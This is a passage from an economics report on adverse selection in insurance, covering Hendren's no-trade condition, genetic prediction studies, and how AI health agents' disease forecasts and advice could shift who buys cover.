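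Reclassification risk is not always the smaller problem. The buyers in the example are only mildly risk-averse. With a utility function of −1/wealth, which makes them four times as risk-averse, the gamble over premiums would cost 0.31 rather than 0.08. The example also assumes that insurers sell to everyone at a fair price, whereas real insurers refuse some applicants. If the insurers in the example identified the high-risk buyers and turned them away, the figure would be 90.25, almost exactly as bad as when only buyers know their risk.

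The average also shows little about how people who receive bad news fare. Each high-risk buyer loses 10.24, more than a tenth of their wealth, when types become known. Someone who sees insurance mainly as protection for the unlucky may care more about that loss than about any difference in the last column.

### When learning is a choice

If knowing their own risk makes people worse off on average, it is puzzling that anyone would seek to learn it. In *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets*, Doherty and Thistle (1996) argue that buyers' reasons for becoming informed depend on whether insurers can see that they are informed.

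Suppose some buyers already know whether they are high-risk, while others know only that they have a 20% chance of being high-risk. One of the uninformed buyers is offered a free test, whose value is calculated below.

| What insurers can see | Without the test | With the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took it and the result | 91.04 | 90.96 | −0.08 |
| Who took it but not the result | 91.04 | 90.24 | −0.80 |
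| Neither | 89.90 | 90.12 | +0.22 |

If insurers can see which buyers don't know their own risk, they can safely sell those buyers full cover at the average price. Buyers who take a test that reveals their risk give up that policy, so a sensible buyer refuses the test.

If insurers can't see who has taken the test, anyone with a bad result can claim to be uninformed. Insurers then have to limit the policy for uninformed buyers to about 12.4 of cover, so that high-risk buyers won't want it. They must also cut the low-risk policy to about 7.2, so that uninformed buyers won't take it. Each buyer now gains by taking the test, because they can pick the policy that suits the result. Yet all of them would be better off untested in a market where insurers could see that they hadn't taken it.

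Dionne and colleagues explain that once insurers expect everyone to take the test, they stop selling a separate policy for the uninformed, and the market returns to the two policies worth 90.24 on average. The test then has no value, because an untested buyer who chose the low-risk policy would do equally well. Even a small fee would deter people from taking it, and insurers' expectations would then be wrong. The market therefore has one stable outcome if the test is expensive and another if it is free, but none if the fee is small.

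Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow studied the case in which insurers can see who is informed. *Consumer Risk Perceptions and Information in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (Ligon and Thistle, 1996) reports that Crocker and Snow found that information has negative value to buyers who start with no private knowledge. For buyers who already know something, more information can help or hurt. It may let insurers tell high-risk and low-risk buyers apart more easily, but it may also force low-risk buyers to give up more cover to show that they are low-risk.

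Ligon and Thistle also show that Doherty and Thistle's result holds whether information is exact or noisy and whether insurers compete or one has a monopoly. If insurers can't see who is informed, learning one's risk type never has negative value to the buyer. But the result takes the available policies as given. Insurers may change them when information gets cheaper, and buyers may lose more from the change than they gain from knowing their risk. Lagerlöf and Schottmüller's *Monopoly Insurance and Endogenous Information* (2016) finds that cheaper information can hurt both a monopoly insurer and its customer. In their model, the insurer sells everyone less than full cover, partly to discourage customers from investigating their own risk.

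The outcome may be different for life insurance. Dionne and colleagues describe work by Michael Hoy and Mattias Polborn, in which people choose how much life cover to buy and can buy it from many insurers. Someone who learns that they are likely to die early can buy more for their family, and someone with good news can buy less. These choices benefit buyers, but they also lead to a higher price. Hoy and Polborn constructed cases in which a new test makes everyone better off, everyone worse off, or some people better off and others worse off.

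Some people also dislike knowing their risk. In a model by Michael Hoel and colleagues, covered in the same survey, people differ in how anxious they would be about future illness, and some buyers refuse even a free test that insurers can't see.

### An agent that forecasts without being asked

In these models, a person decides whether to take a test, but an AI agent can remove that decision. If ChatGPT's unprompted health updates started to include disease forecasts, users would get them at no extra cost, possibly without ever having chosen to.

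A genetic test ordered by a doctor usually appears in the patient's medical record, but a health forecast that an AI agent gives in conversation may not. Such forecasts therefore seem closest to the case in which insurers can see neither the test nor its result. This is an inference from theory, since the models predate these agents and no one has measured the effect in a real insurance market.

If it is right, agents could also affect people who never receive a forecast. In the example, uninformed buyers can get full cover at the average price only because insurers know they are uninformed. Once most applicants might have seen a forecast, an applicant who hasn't seen one can't prove it. Turning off an agent's forecasts would help with insurance only if the insurer could verify that they were off, and even then the applicant might have uploaded the same records to another agent.

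The forecast doesn't need to include an exact probability. Ligon and Thistle point out that buyers can work out the probabilities from the prices when insurers sell separate policies to each risk type. If a policy charges 1.07 for 10.7 of cover, its buyers have about a 10% chance of loss. Users only need to learn which group they belong to, so it would be enough for an agent to recommend one policy over the other.

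Hirshleifer's point about timing suggests that the agent could partly remedy the problem by encouraging users to buy long-term cover before it forecasts anything. It would have to encourage all users equally, because if it told only high-risk users to buy first, the advice would reveal the forecast to them and the insurer would face adverse selection as before. Users who later received a low-risk forecast would also have to keep paying, or premiums would rise for those who stayed.

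Some experimental evidence suggests that forecasts could also reduce demand directly. In two large surveys and a laboratory experiment, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020) found that people would pay more for insurance when the underlying risk was uncertain than when they knew it. They were studying the opposite case, where insurers know more about a risk than their customers do. But if the finding carries over, users might pay less for insurance once an agent gave them a definite figure for their risk, even if that risk was no lower than they had expected.

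The medical examination in underwriting can also inform applicants of their own risk. According to *The Theory of Risk Classification* (Crocker, Rothschild and Snow, 2025), whether it is efficient to let insurers sort applicants by risk depends partly on whether applicants learn their own risk in the process. If AI agents had already told applicants their risk, the examination would add much less reclassification risk, and the case for letting insurers see the same information would be stronger.

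### Forecasts that help people stay healthy

In the cases so far, learning one's risk only changes who pays. Hirshleifer made an exception for information that people can use to produce more, such as a weather forecast that helps farmers decide what to plant. In health, the equivalent is information that people can use to prevent illness. For example, someone who learns that they are likely to develop diabetes may be able to avoid it.

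Suppose high-risk buyers in the example can lower their chance of loss at no cost once they know about it. A fall from 30% to 24.4% would bring the average back up to 91.04, even if insurers still couldn't tell the types apart. With any larger reduction, people would be better off than if nobody had learned anything. This comparison counts only money and leaves out the value of avoiding the illness itself.

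For some diseases a reduction of that size is realistic. *Genetic testing with primary prevention and moral hazard* cites a finding that people in a lifestyle programme reduced their risk of developing diabetes by 58%. However, that figure is the effect of the programme, and most people who receive a forecast will not get a programme with it. When nobody can yet prevent the disease, a forecast has only disadvantages.

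Insurance can also weaken a buyer's reason to reduce a known risk, because a fully insured high-risk buyer saves no money by being careful unless the insurer can observe the effort and reward it with a lower premium. Peter, Richter and Thistle (2017), in *Endogenous information, adverse selection, and prevention*, assume that insurers can't observe this effort. A genetic test still has value in their model because people can adjust their behaviour to the result, but the risk of a worse insurance offer lowers that value. Bardey and De Donder (2024), in *A Welfare Analysis of Genetic Testing in Health Insurance Markets*, assume that insurers can observe prevention. They argue that few people take genetic tests today because the tests are costly and seldom point to useful prevention, so insurers can still pool everyone in the same policy. As tests become cheaper and more informative, more people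 will take them, and insurers may switch to separate policies for different risks.

An agent that made prevention easier, for example by booking a screening appointment, would make the forecast more valuable and speed up this switch. The right rule for insurers then becomes harder to choose. Peter and colleagues rank a duty to disclose test results as the best of four policies and a ban on insurers' use of them as the worst, with nobody losing from a move up the ranking. But *Genetic Testing and Genetic Discrimination* (Posey and Thistle, 2021) shows that this ranking can fail when a bad result makes insurance so expensive that some high-risk people stop buying it. If keeping everyone insured requires low-risk buyers to subsidise the rest, a ban may leave some people better off and others worse off than the alternatives.

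## How much private knowledge does it take to break a market?

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's two-type market, private knowledge left low-risk buyers with very little cover, but insurers still sold some cover to everyone. Real insurers sometimes refuse whole groups of people at any price. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) works out how much private knowledge makes refusal the sensible choice. Other economists have since used the same measure to estimate how genetic prediction could affect critical illness insurance, and it could be used for AI agents too.

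### The no-trade condition

Take a person with wealth w who has a chance p of losing an amount l. An insurer offers a tiny amount of cover. It pays £1 if the loss happens, and the customer pays a premium of c pounds if it doesn't. An extra pound is worth more to someone who has just suffered a loss, and economists write the value of that extra pound as u′. The customer gains from the policy if:

p × u′(w − l) > (1 − p) × c × u′(w)

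Rearranging this gives the highest premium the customer will pay:

c = p/(1 − p) × u′(w − l)/u′(w)

The first fraction is the odds of a loss and also the fair price of this policy, because an insurer that sold only to people with risk p would break even at that premium. The second fraction shows how far above the fair price the customer is willing to pay.

Anyone at higher risk would want the same policy, so the insurer has to charge for the average risk of everyone at p or above. If that average is m, the insurer breaks even at a premium of m/(1 − m). There is no trade if this is more than anyone will pay, which means that for every p:

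u′(w − l)/u′(w) ≤ [m/(1 − m)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

The left side depends only on how much people value insurance, and the right side only on how risk varies among them. Subtracting 1 from the right side gives the implicit tax, which is how much a buyer must overpay, relative to their own risk, to join a pool with everyone riskier. The implicit taxes for the five buyers in the premium spiral are as follows.

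| Buyer | Own risk | Average risk of this buyer and everyone riskier | Implicit tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2% | 0.6% | 201% |
| Ben | 0.4% | 0.7% | 76% |
| Cara | 0.6% | 0.8% | 34% |
| Dev | 0.8% | 0.9% | 13% |
| Eve | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

These buyers would pay up to 30% above their fair prices. That extra 30% covers Dev's implicit tax but not Cara's, so the spiral stops with Dev and Eve still insured.

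Eve's tax is zero because nobody is riskier than she is, so an insurer could in principle always sell to her. Hendren describes two ways in which even this trade can disappear. First, risks may run up to near certainty. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, for example, everyone's implicit tax is at least 100%. Second, a policy may have to attract a minimum share of people to be worth setting up. Hendren reports the lowest implicit tax among the least risky 80% of people, mainly because the sample is too small to give good estimates for the riskiest. This limit also suits a market in which a policy must attract at least a fifth of people to be worth selling. The estimates below all use this measure.

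Akerlof's argument about used cars concerned a single product on fixed terms, but Hendren's condition rules out any possible policy or menu of policies, including the pairs of high-cover and low-cover policies that Rothschild and Stiglitz proposed.

People would tolerate a higher tax if the loss would hurt them more. Hendren considers a loss that cuts someone's spending by 10%. If their risk aversion is 3 on a standard measure, an extra pound after the loss is worth (1/0.9)³ = 1.37 times as much as before, so they would accept a tax of up to 37%. The square-root buyers in the two-type market, who stood to lose 64 of their 100, would accept up to 67%.

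### What people know that underwriters don't

Hendren measured private knowledge using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Between 1993 and 2008, respondents estimated the percentage chance that they would move to a nursing home within five years, that their health would limit their work within ten, or that they would live to a certain age. Later rounds recorded what happened.

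Hendren then used insurers' confidential underwriting guidelines to work out which of these people an insurer would have refused. For each group, he tested whether people's own estimates still helped predict what happened to them once he had accounted for the facts insurers use to set prices. If they did, people knew something the underwriter did not. Many people answer such questions with 0, 50 or 100, so Hendren modelled the errors in their answers before estimating the implicit tax.

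| Insurance | People whom insurers would refuse | People who could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 83% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 43% | 35% |

In all three markets, people whom insurers would refuse had private knowledge of their risk. Hendren could not rule out that people who could buy insurance had none. This helps to explain why insurers refuse some applicants instead of charging them more. Only 22.5% of those refused long-term care insurance entered a nursing home within five years, so they still had plenty of risk to insure. But a woman who has had a stroke may know whether her children will look after her and how hard she will work at physiotherapy, while the insurer knows only about the stroke. Hendren concludes that sick people differ from one another more than healthy people do, in ways that an insurer cannot see.

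Long-term care insurers refused everyone over 80, however healthy, which fits the finding that healthy people's own estimates began to predict nursing home entry at around that age. The results may also explain why earlier researchers found little adverse selection in life and long-term care insurance. They studied policyholders, after insurers had turned away the people with the most private knowledge.

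The evidence is strongest for long-term care. Hendren cites research suggesting that most 65-year-olds would not pay more than 60% above the fair price for this insurance, well below 83%. For disability insurance, estimates of what people would pay range from 46% to 109%, so a tax of 66% might not stop all trade, although Hendren thinks those estimates are too high. For life insurance, the gap between 43% and 35% could be due to chance. The survey also lacked the blood and urine tests that life and disability insurers sometimes use, so their underwriters may have been able to see some of what looks like private knowledge.

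Later work uses these figures as benchmarks, with 7% to 35% for markets that function and 43% to 83% for markets that have collapsed. The boundary between the two ranges comes entirely from the life insurance estimates, so it is much less certain than it looks.

### What genetic prediction could do to critical illness insurance

*Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, updated May 2026) is the closest study to the case of an AI agent that knows more than the underwriter. It examines how much adverse selection would follow if customers knew their polygenic indexes and insurers were not allowed to use them. The paper uses genetic data and health records from nearly 500,000 people in UK Biobank, the study on which Delphi-2M was trained.

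A polygenic index adds up the small effects of genetic variants on a person's risk of a disease. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of people with and without the disease, usually in samples of more than 100,000. Larger samples give better estimates, so the indexes should keep improving until they approach the disease's heritability, the share of the variation in risk that comes from genes. Two kinds of heritability estimate give a range for how good the indexes could become. The lower estimate comes from the variants that researchers commonly measure, and the higher one comes from comparing identical and non-identical twins. The economists do not predict when the indexes will reach either level.

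In the model, everyone buys critical illness cover at 35 and keeps it until 65. The insurer knows each customer's age, weight, blood pressure, smoking, drinking, family history and other risk factors. Its standard risk class includes everyone whose risk is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average, and they all pay the same price.

For a policy that covers only prostate cancer, the average man in the standard class has a 5.2% chance of diagnosis by 65. Without genetic information, the implicit tax is just 6.3%, because underwriting has already removed most of the differences. If the men know their current polygenic indexes, their risks spread out. A man at the 80th percentile now has a risk of 7.7%, and the fifth of men above him average about 11.8%. His implicit tax is therefore:

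(0.118/0.882) ÷ (0.077/0.923) − 1 = 60%

With a future index of the lower accuracy, the risk among men the insurer charges the same price would range from 0.4% at the 5th percentile to 16.5% at the 95th, and the tax would be 87%. With the higher accuracy, the tax would be 427%.

The table gives the results for all seven diseases, and for policies that cover them together.

| Policy | No genetic knowledge | Current index | Future index, lower accuracy | Future index, higher accuracy |
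|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6.3% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 134.2% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6.3% | 26.5% | 61.5% | 410.1% |
| Breast cancer (women) | 7.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 109.8% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 5.8% | 37.0% | 71.4% | Over 1,000% |
| Schizophrenia | 5.8% | 42.1% | 178.3% | Over 1,000% |
| Prostate cancer (men) | 6.3% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 426.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.0% | 117.9% | Over 1,000% | Over 1,000% |
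| Combined policy, women | 9.0% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 145.6% |
| Combined policy, men | 8.9% | 30.8% | 54.4% | 243.9% |

The combined policies matter most, because real critical illness insurance typically covers 20 to 50 conditions. A high genetic risk of one disease does little to predict the risk of the others, so combining them reduces the differences between customers. The taxes on the combined policies fall within Hendren's range for working markets with current indexes, but within or above his range for collapsed markets with future ones. The figures for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia are enormous partly because these diseases rarely begin between 35 and 65, so most people's risk is close to zero and even a small pooled price is many times what their own risk would justify.

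How much private knowledge an index gives customers depends on how much it adds to what insurers can already predict. On their own, the current indexes for type 2 diabetes and prostate cancer explain 7.4% and 9.9% of the variation in risk. But insurers can already predict diabetes fairly well from weight and similar facts, so the diabetes index adds only 3.6 percentage points to the variation they can explain. The prostate cancer index adds 8.3 points and produces a much higher implicit tax.

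Azevedo and colleagues also calculated that if insurers did no underwriting and customers knew only their ordinary risk factors, the tax on the combined policies would be 69% for men and 65% for women. That is about twice the tax that current genetic indexes produce when insurers do underwrite. So customers may not need genetic indexes to have a large advantage over an insurer that asks few questions.

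### From an implicit tax to a shrinking market

To estimate how many people would stop buying, which an implicit tax does not show, Azevedo and colleagues built a model of supply and demand using American survey data on heart disease and each person's aversion to risk. They set the insurer's running costs and the financial damage of illness so that, without genetic knowledge, 30% of potential customers would buy and insurers would pay out half of premiums as claims. Both targets roughly match the real market.

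When everyone knows their current index, the share who buy falls from 30% to 21.4%. With a future index of either accuracy, it falls to zero. The implicit tax for this policy is 19% with the current index and between 52% and 96% with future ones, so in this model even a tax within the range for working markets drives away more than a quarter of customers. The economists warn that other models could give different results. In their model, running costs take up so much of the premium that most buyers gain little from insurance, so a collapse would do less harm than it might seem.

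All these figures are for a market in which everyone knows their polygenic index. If only 10% of people do, there is little adverse selection even with future indexes. If 50% do, the taxes on all the single-disease policies are still dangerously high with future indexes. The tax on the combined policies is just below Hendren's range for collapsed markets if those indexes have the lower accuracy, and within that range if they have the higher. Few people know their indexes today, which fits with the growth of the critical illness market.

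The results depend on some other assumptions:

- **Customers use forecasts rationally.** They combine the index correctly with everything else they know about their risk. Some websites and testing companies already do this for them, but people may ignore the result or misunderstand it.
- **Nobody lets a policy lapse.** Real customers often stop paying. If those with good news leave first, the pool gets worse over time, while people who leave for unrelated reasons would make private knowledge matter less.
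- **Prediction from non-genetic data does not improve.** If insurers got better at it, they could recover some of the customers' advantage. The economists think this unlikely to matter much, because standard formulas for heart disease risk have improved only modestly since 1998.

The study also had no data on the same people at both 35 and 65. It used people who joined UK Biobank between 40 and 69, and adjusted facts such as blood pressure to what they would typically be at 65. The insurer in the model may therefore know more than a real underwriter could learn about a 35-year-old, in which case the true advantage from genetic knowledge would be larger than the study estimated. The sample included only people of European ancestry, because good indexes are not yet available for others.

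### Why older studies found small effects

Before polygenic indexes, actuaries mostly studied rare diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Angus Macdonald and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh simulated the lives of people in affected families as they learned of the disease, took or declined a test, bought insurance, fell ill and died. Their models covered six disorders, including Huntington's disease and inherited breast cancer. They assumed people with bad results would buy insurance at a rate of up to 25% a year, compared with 1% to 5% for everyone else.

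Even so, the effect on prices was small. *Inherited Heart Disorders and Implications for Life Insurance and Health Insurance* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2018) reports that premiums would rise by at most 0.6% for life insurance and 1.2% for critical illness cover if insurers could not use genetic tests but could still ask about family history. If insurers could not ask about family history either, the rises would be at most 2% and 2.9%.

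Robert Howard reached a very different answer with a model he built for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries in 2014. In the model, people who had tested positive for one of 13 disorders would account for 12% of the annual cost of life insurance claims, and death rates among policyholders aged 20 to 60 would rise by 36% for men and 58% for women. The institute (2016) used this research to warn legislators that premiums could rise by 30% for men and 50% for women. For critical illness insurance, it estimated that the cost of claims would rise by 26%, according to Insurance Portal's *Genetic testing risks examined*.

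Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much insurance people buy. Howard assumed that 75% of those who tested positive would take out $1 million of life cover, while Macdonald's team assumed that people who tested positive would buy more often but not in larger amounts. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a gene that makes a claim ten times as likely. If people with the gene are five times as likely as others to buy cover, the break-even premium rises by about 4%. If they also buy ten times as much cover each, it rises by about 42%.

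Howard's model also left out family history, but many carriers would have symptoms or an affected relative to declare, which would reveal them to an underwriter. About three-quarters of the model's extra claims came from four inherited heart disorders, whose risks may be overstated. Haçarız and colleagues point out that published death rates for the disorder they studied, which thickens the heart muscle, count resuscitated patients and some heart transplant patients as deaths. Excluding them lowers the annual death rate between ages 30 and 59 from 0.90% to 0.56%. So Howard's figures are better read as a warning about very large purchases than as a forecast.

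Some actuaries studied common diseases, with mixed results. *The Impact of Multifactorial Genetic Disorders on Critical Illness Insurance* (Macdonald, Pritchard and Tapadar, 2006) simulated UK Biobank as it was starting to recruit, and concluded that such a study would have limited ability to separate applicants into reliable risk classes. *Modelling adverse selection in the presence of a common genetic disorder* (Macdonald and McIvor, 2009) found that, for breast cancer, many genes with small effects could cost insurers far more than rare genes, because many more people carry them. The market could disappear if customers were not very risk-averse.

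Macdonald and Tapadar (2010) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Multifactorial genetic disorders and adverse selection*, a study of heart attacks and critical illness insurance. They found that in many cases low-risk people would still rather pay the average price than go without cover. Adverse selection appeared only if people had little aversion to risk, stood to lose relatively little, or faced implausibly large genetic differences. Hendren's condition involves the same comparison between what people will pay and what the pool costs them. The main change since 2010 is in how large a genetic difference researchers consider plausible.

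More recent simulations of heart disease in *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders* (Zhao, Salter-Townshend and O'Hagan, 2023) gave similar results. The accuracy of the polygenic index had the largest effect on premiums, but the share of people who knew their index also had a substantial effect. The older findings of small effects are therefore probably right for rare genes, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a forecast that sorts everyone in a risk class.

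### Applying the method to AI agents

Nobody has estimated the implicit tax that AI agents create, so what follows is inference. The same calculation would work with an agent's forecast in place of the polygenic index. What matters is how much the forecast adds to what underwriters already know, and how many applicants have one:

spread of private risk in a risk class = take-up × spread among people with a forecast

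This is exact if "spread" means variance, the forecasts are right on average, and everyone without a forecast assumes they have the average risk for their class.

In the earlier risk class of 1,000 people with an average risk of 0.6%, an agent could identify 750 people at 0.4% and 250 at 1.2%. If everyone has the agent's forecast, the safer group faces an implicit tax of 50%. If half have it and those with low-risk forecasts leave, the 500 people without a forecast face a tax of 20%, because they share the pool with 125 people who know they are high-risk. At 10% take-up, the tax on people without a forecast is only 3%. A very accurate agent with few users would therefore do little damage to the pool, unless those users bought very large policies.

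Agents could lead more people to use genetic prediction. Tens of millions of people have bought home genetic tests, often to explore their ancestry. If they could give their genetic data to an agent that calculated polygenic indexes and combined them with medical records and family history, many could learn their disease risk without taking another test. Because the agent would do the calculations, it would also be more realistic to assume that people combine their information correctly.

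The comparison with genetics is weaker for other kinds of health data. A polygenic index is fixed at conception and can predict disease decades ahead, whereas heart rate, sleep and blood tests mostly reflect present health. They probably add less to a 30-year forecast made at 35, and more to a forecast for the next few years. But an agent that monitors its user's health continuously could help the user time an application, by waiting until the first worrying sign and applying before it reached the medical record. The model by Azevedo and colleagues would miss this kind of adverse selection, because everyone in it buys at 35.

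Insurers also have more ways to respond. Even where the law bars them from obtaining genetic data, in many places they could still ask about blood tests or watch readings, or return to medical examinations. The 69% and 65% taxes without underwriting suggest that policies with few health questions are most at risk, since an agent could give its user a large advantage just by explaining an ordinary medical record.

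A direct study would start with people applying for insurance. Researchers would save everything the underwriter saw and everything the applicant's agent held on that day, then make one forecast from the underwriter's file and another from both sets of data. After several years of diagnoses and deaths, they could check both forecasts and calculate the implicit tax within each of the insurer's actual risk classes. They would also need to record how many applicants had seen a forecast, how much cover they bought and who later let their policies lapse.

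Hendren's survey method is a cheaper way to test what users learn. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group access to a health agent, ask everyone to estimate their own chance of a serious illness in the next five years, and see whose estimates proved more accurate. If the agent's users did no better after accounting for what an underwriter would know, the agent would have given them no useful private knowledge, even if its model scored well on a benchmark.

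## Do people act on private health knowledge, and would agents make them act on it more?

Private knowledge harms an insurance market only if people use it when they buy. Azevedo and colleagues assumed that everyone who knew their polygenic index would do so. In practice, some people respond strongly to bad news about their health, but many do nothing, and policyholders often renew out of habit. An AI agent could change this behaviour even if it told its user nothing new.

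### What people do after bad news

Huntington's disease offers an unusually clear test of whether people act on private health knowledge. A single inherited mutation causes this fatal brain disorder, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying it. Carriers will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients then need care for at least ten years on average. Since 1993, a genetic test has been able to identify carriers with certainty.

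*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) used a study of about 1,000 people in the US and Canada who had a close relative, usually a parent, with Huntington's disease. None had symptoms or had taken the genetic test when they joined, but about a tenth took it later. The table compares participants' ownership of long-term care insurance with that of Americans aged 65 or under in the survey that Hendren used.

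| Group | Chance of carrying the mutation | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Almost 0% | 9.9% |
| At risk, not tested | 40% to 50% | 24.8% |
| Tested, carriers | 100% | 49.2% |
| Tested, not carriers | 0% | 18.8% |

Insurers mostly couldn't detect this risk. They asked on their forms whether applicants had Huntington's disease but not whether a parent had it, and they typically requested records only from doctors seen in the past 18 months. Someone who carried the mutation but had no symptoms therefore paid the same premium as anyone else. Oster and colleagues calculated that an ordinary buyer could expect to get back about 82 cents per dollar of premium. A 40-year-old with a 50% risk could expect $2.40, and someone known to carry the mutation could expect almost $4.

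The figures for tested people come from only 71 survey responses by carriers and 32 by non-carriers, and some people answered more than once. The researchers also had to infer test results from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk. But before being tested, the tested people were about as likely to own insurance as those who never took the test, which makes it less likely that carriers owned more insurance simply because cautious people get tested.

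About half of the known carriers still had no cover, even though it would have returned several times what they would have paid for it. Some may have expected Medicaid, the public scheme for Americans on low incomes, to pay for their care. Others may have wrongly assumed that insurers would refuse them. The data can't separate these explanations, but an AI agent that had read the application form could easily correct the mistake about insurers.

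Most people at risk also avoid finding out. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, report that fewer than 10% take the test before they have symptoms, although it takes little time or money. Those who don't take it tend to be optimistic about their chances.

Huntington's disease is too rare to affect the whole market, so Oster and colleagues estimated how many people would need similar knowledge to do so. In their model of a single insurer, once about 2.5% of the population knew they were almost certain to need care, the insurer would raise its price so far that only those people would buy. A different assumption about demand raised the threshold to 5%. They estimated that about 0.1% of the population could learn they were in this group from the genetic tests of the time. An agent's forecasts will rarely be as certain as a Huntington's test, so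 these thresholds don't apply directly to AI agents.

Testing for the APOE gene gives weaker information to many more people. About 15% of the population carry a variant called e4. One copy raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease two- to threefold, and two copies about fifteenfold or more. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) followed 148 adult children of Alzheimer's patients in a randomised trial called REVEAL. Everyone received a risk estimate based on sex and family history, and a randomly chosen group also learned their APOE result.

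Within a year, about 17% of those who learned they had e4 had changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 2% of those who learned they did not have it and 4% of those who received no result. These percentages correspond to roughly eight, one and two people. Zick and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because it weakened when they tested how much it depended on their sample. They found no significant effect on health, life or disability insurance.

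In a second REVEAL trial, every participant learned their result. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) reports that 23.7% of people with e4 had increased their long-term care cover or planned to, compared with 8.7% of people with two copies of the most common variant. These figures count plans and purchases together. A systematic review, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, found the intention to change cover only among people with e4 who had approached the study themselves. People who seek out a risk estimate may be the most likely to act on it, so the trials may overstate how people would respond to a forecast they never requested.

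Life insurance purchases have responded less. *Life Insurance and Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Armstrong, Weber and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 636 women who had received counselling or testing through a clinic at the University of Pennsylvania. Only 27 (4%) had since increased their life cover, and six had reduced it. Women who carried a harmful mutation in one of the BRCA genes, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, had about five times the odds of increasing their cover, though with so few purchases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to fourteen. An earlier study of one large Utah family found no link between BRCA results and life insurance, but it measured how much cover people held rather than whether they had changed it.

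Fear of insurers may have had a larger effect than the desire to buy insurance. More than half of the clinic's patients rated possible discrimination by life insurers as a moderately or very important concern, and these women were about a third less likely to take the test. None of the women reported that an insurer had refused or cancelled their cover.

People seem to respond most when the bad news concerns exactly what the policy covers. Alzheimer's disease often leads to years of care, which is what long-term care insurance pays for. The link between a BRCA result and life insurance is less direct, and 72% of the women in Armstrong's study already had some life cover. An AI agent could point out such links, for example by telling its user that a policy they had never considered would pay out on the disease the agent had just forecast.

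### Caution pulls the other way

In long-term care insurance, advantageous selection has so far offset much of the effect of private knowledge. Oster and colleagues argue that this balance may not last, because people's private information about disease could grow quickly, while there is little reason to expect their caution to change much.

A hypothetical market of 2,000 people shows how forecasts could shift insurance purchases toward people at higher risk. Half are cautious and have a lower average risk than the rest. Without forecasts, 40% of the cautious people and 10% of the others buy insurance. Forecasts then divide each group into lower-risk and higher-risk people. The higher-risk people become twice as likely to buy as before, and the lower-risk people half as likely.

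| Group of 500 | Chance of a claim | Buyers without forecasts | Buyers with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, good news | 4% | 200 | 100 |
| Cautious, bad news | 12% | 200 | 400 |
| Less cautious, good news | 8% | 50 | 25 |
| Less cautious, bad news | 16% | 50 | 100 |

The average risk in the population is 10%. Without forecasts, the buyers' average is 8.8%, so selection is advantageous. With forecasts, it rises to 11.2% and selection becomes adverse, even though the cautious people are still four times as likely to buy as others with the same kind of news. A market where private knowledge has caused few problems so far could therefore still be vulnerable to AI agents.

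An agent could also weaken advantageous selection without making a forecast. Fang and colleagues linked advantageous selection in Medicare top-up insurance to cognitive ability. If healthier people buy more cover because they understand the product better, an agent that explains it clearly to everyone could bring in more people in poor health.

### When inertia protects the pool

Even people who know their risk may keep the same policy for years because comparing alternatives takes effort. In 2013 the economist Benjamin Handel warned that helping people make better choices could therefore worsen adverse selection, as Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Managing Intelligence*. If it does, the group can end up worse off even though the advice helps each person who follows it.

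Suppose, for example, that the five buyers from the premium spiral all bought the £50,000 policy at £300 before they knew their own risk. They have since learned it, but they all renew out of habit. If an agent then tells each of them whether the policy is worth its price, the same spiral begins, and only Dev and Eve remain, paying £450. The table shows each buyer's gain, which is the value of the cover to them minus the price they pay.

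| Buyer | Value of the cover | Gain when all five renew at £300 | Gain after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £130 | −£170 | £0 |
| Ben | £260 | −£40 | £0 |
| Cara | £390 | £90 | £0 |
| Dev | £520 | £220 | £70 |
| Eve | £650 | £350 | £200 |
| Total | | £450 | £270 |

The agent's good advice saved Ann and Ben £210 between them, but the other three lost £390, leaving the group £180 worse off. The pool had held together through inertia and would break up if people made informed choices.

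The result can reverse if insurance is expensive to provide. Suppose each policy costs the insurer £100 a year to run, so the price for all five is £400. Covering Ann then costs £200 in claims and running costs, but she values the policy at only £130. If everyone renews out of habit, the total gain is −£50. If everyone follows good advice, only Eve stays, at a price of £600, and the total gain is £50. The group is better off even though the market nearly disappears, because most of the policies weren't worth what they cost to provide.

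This second case is relevant to AI agents because running costs and profits take a large share of premiums in the markets for critical illness cover and income protection. Ben Handel, Jonathan Kolstad and Johannes Spinnewijn (2019) showed more generally that the effect of better choices depends on how much people cost to insure, how risk-averse they are and what mistakes they were making before.

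Some mistakes keep people out of insurance. Most British adults without life insurance or similar cover have never considered whether they need it. Those who do look for cover are probably more likely than others to be worried about their health. An agent that got everybody to consider insurance could bring in people of average risk and lower the average cost of the pool. So whether better choices raise or lower the pool's average risk depends partly on whether people had been keeping insurance out of habit or had never thought about buying it.

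### Software that helps people choose

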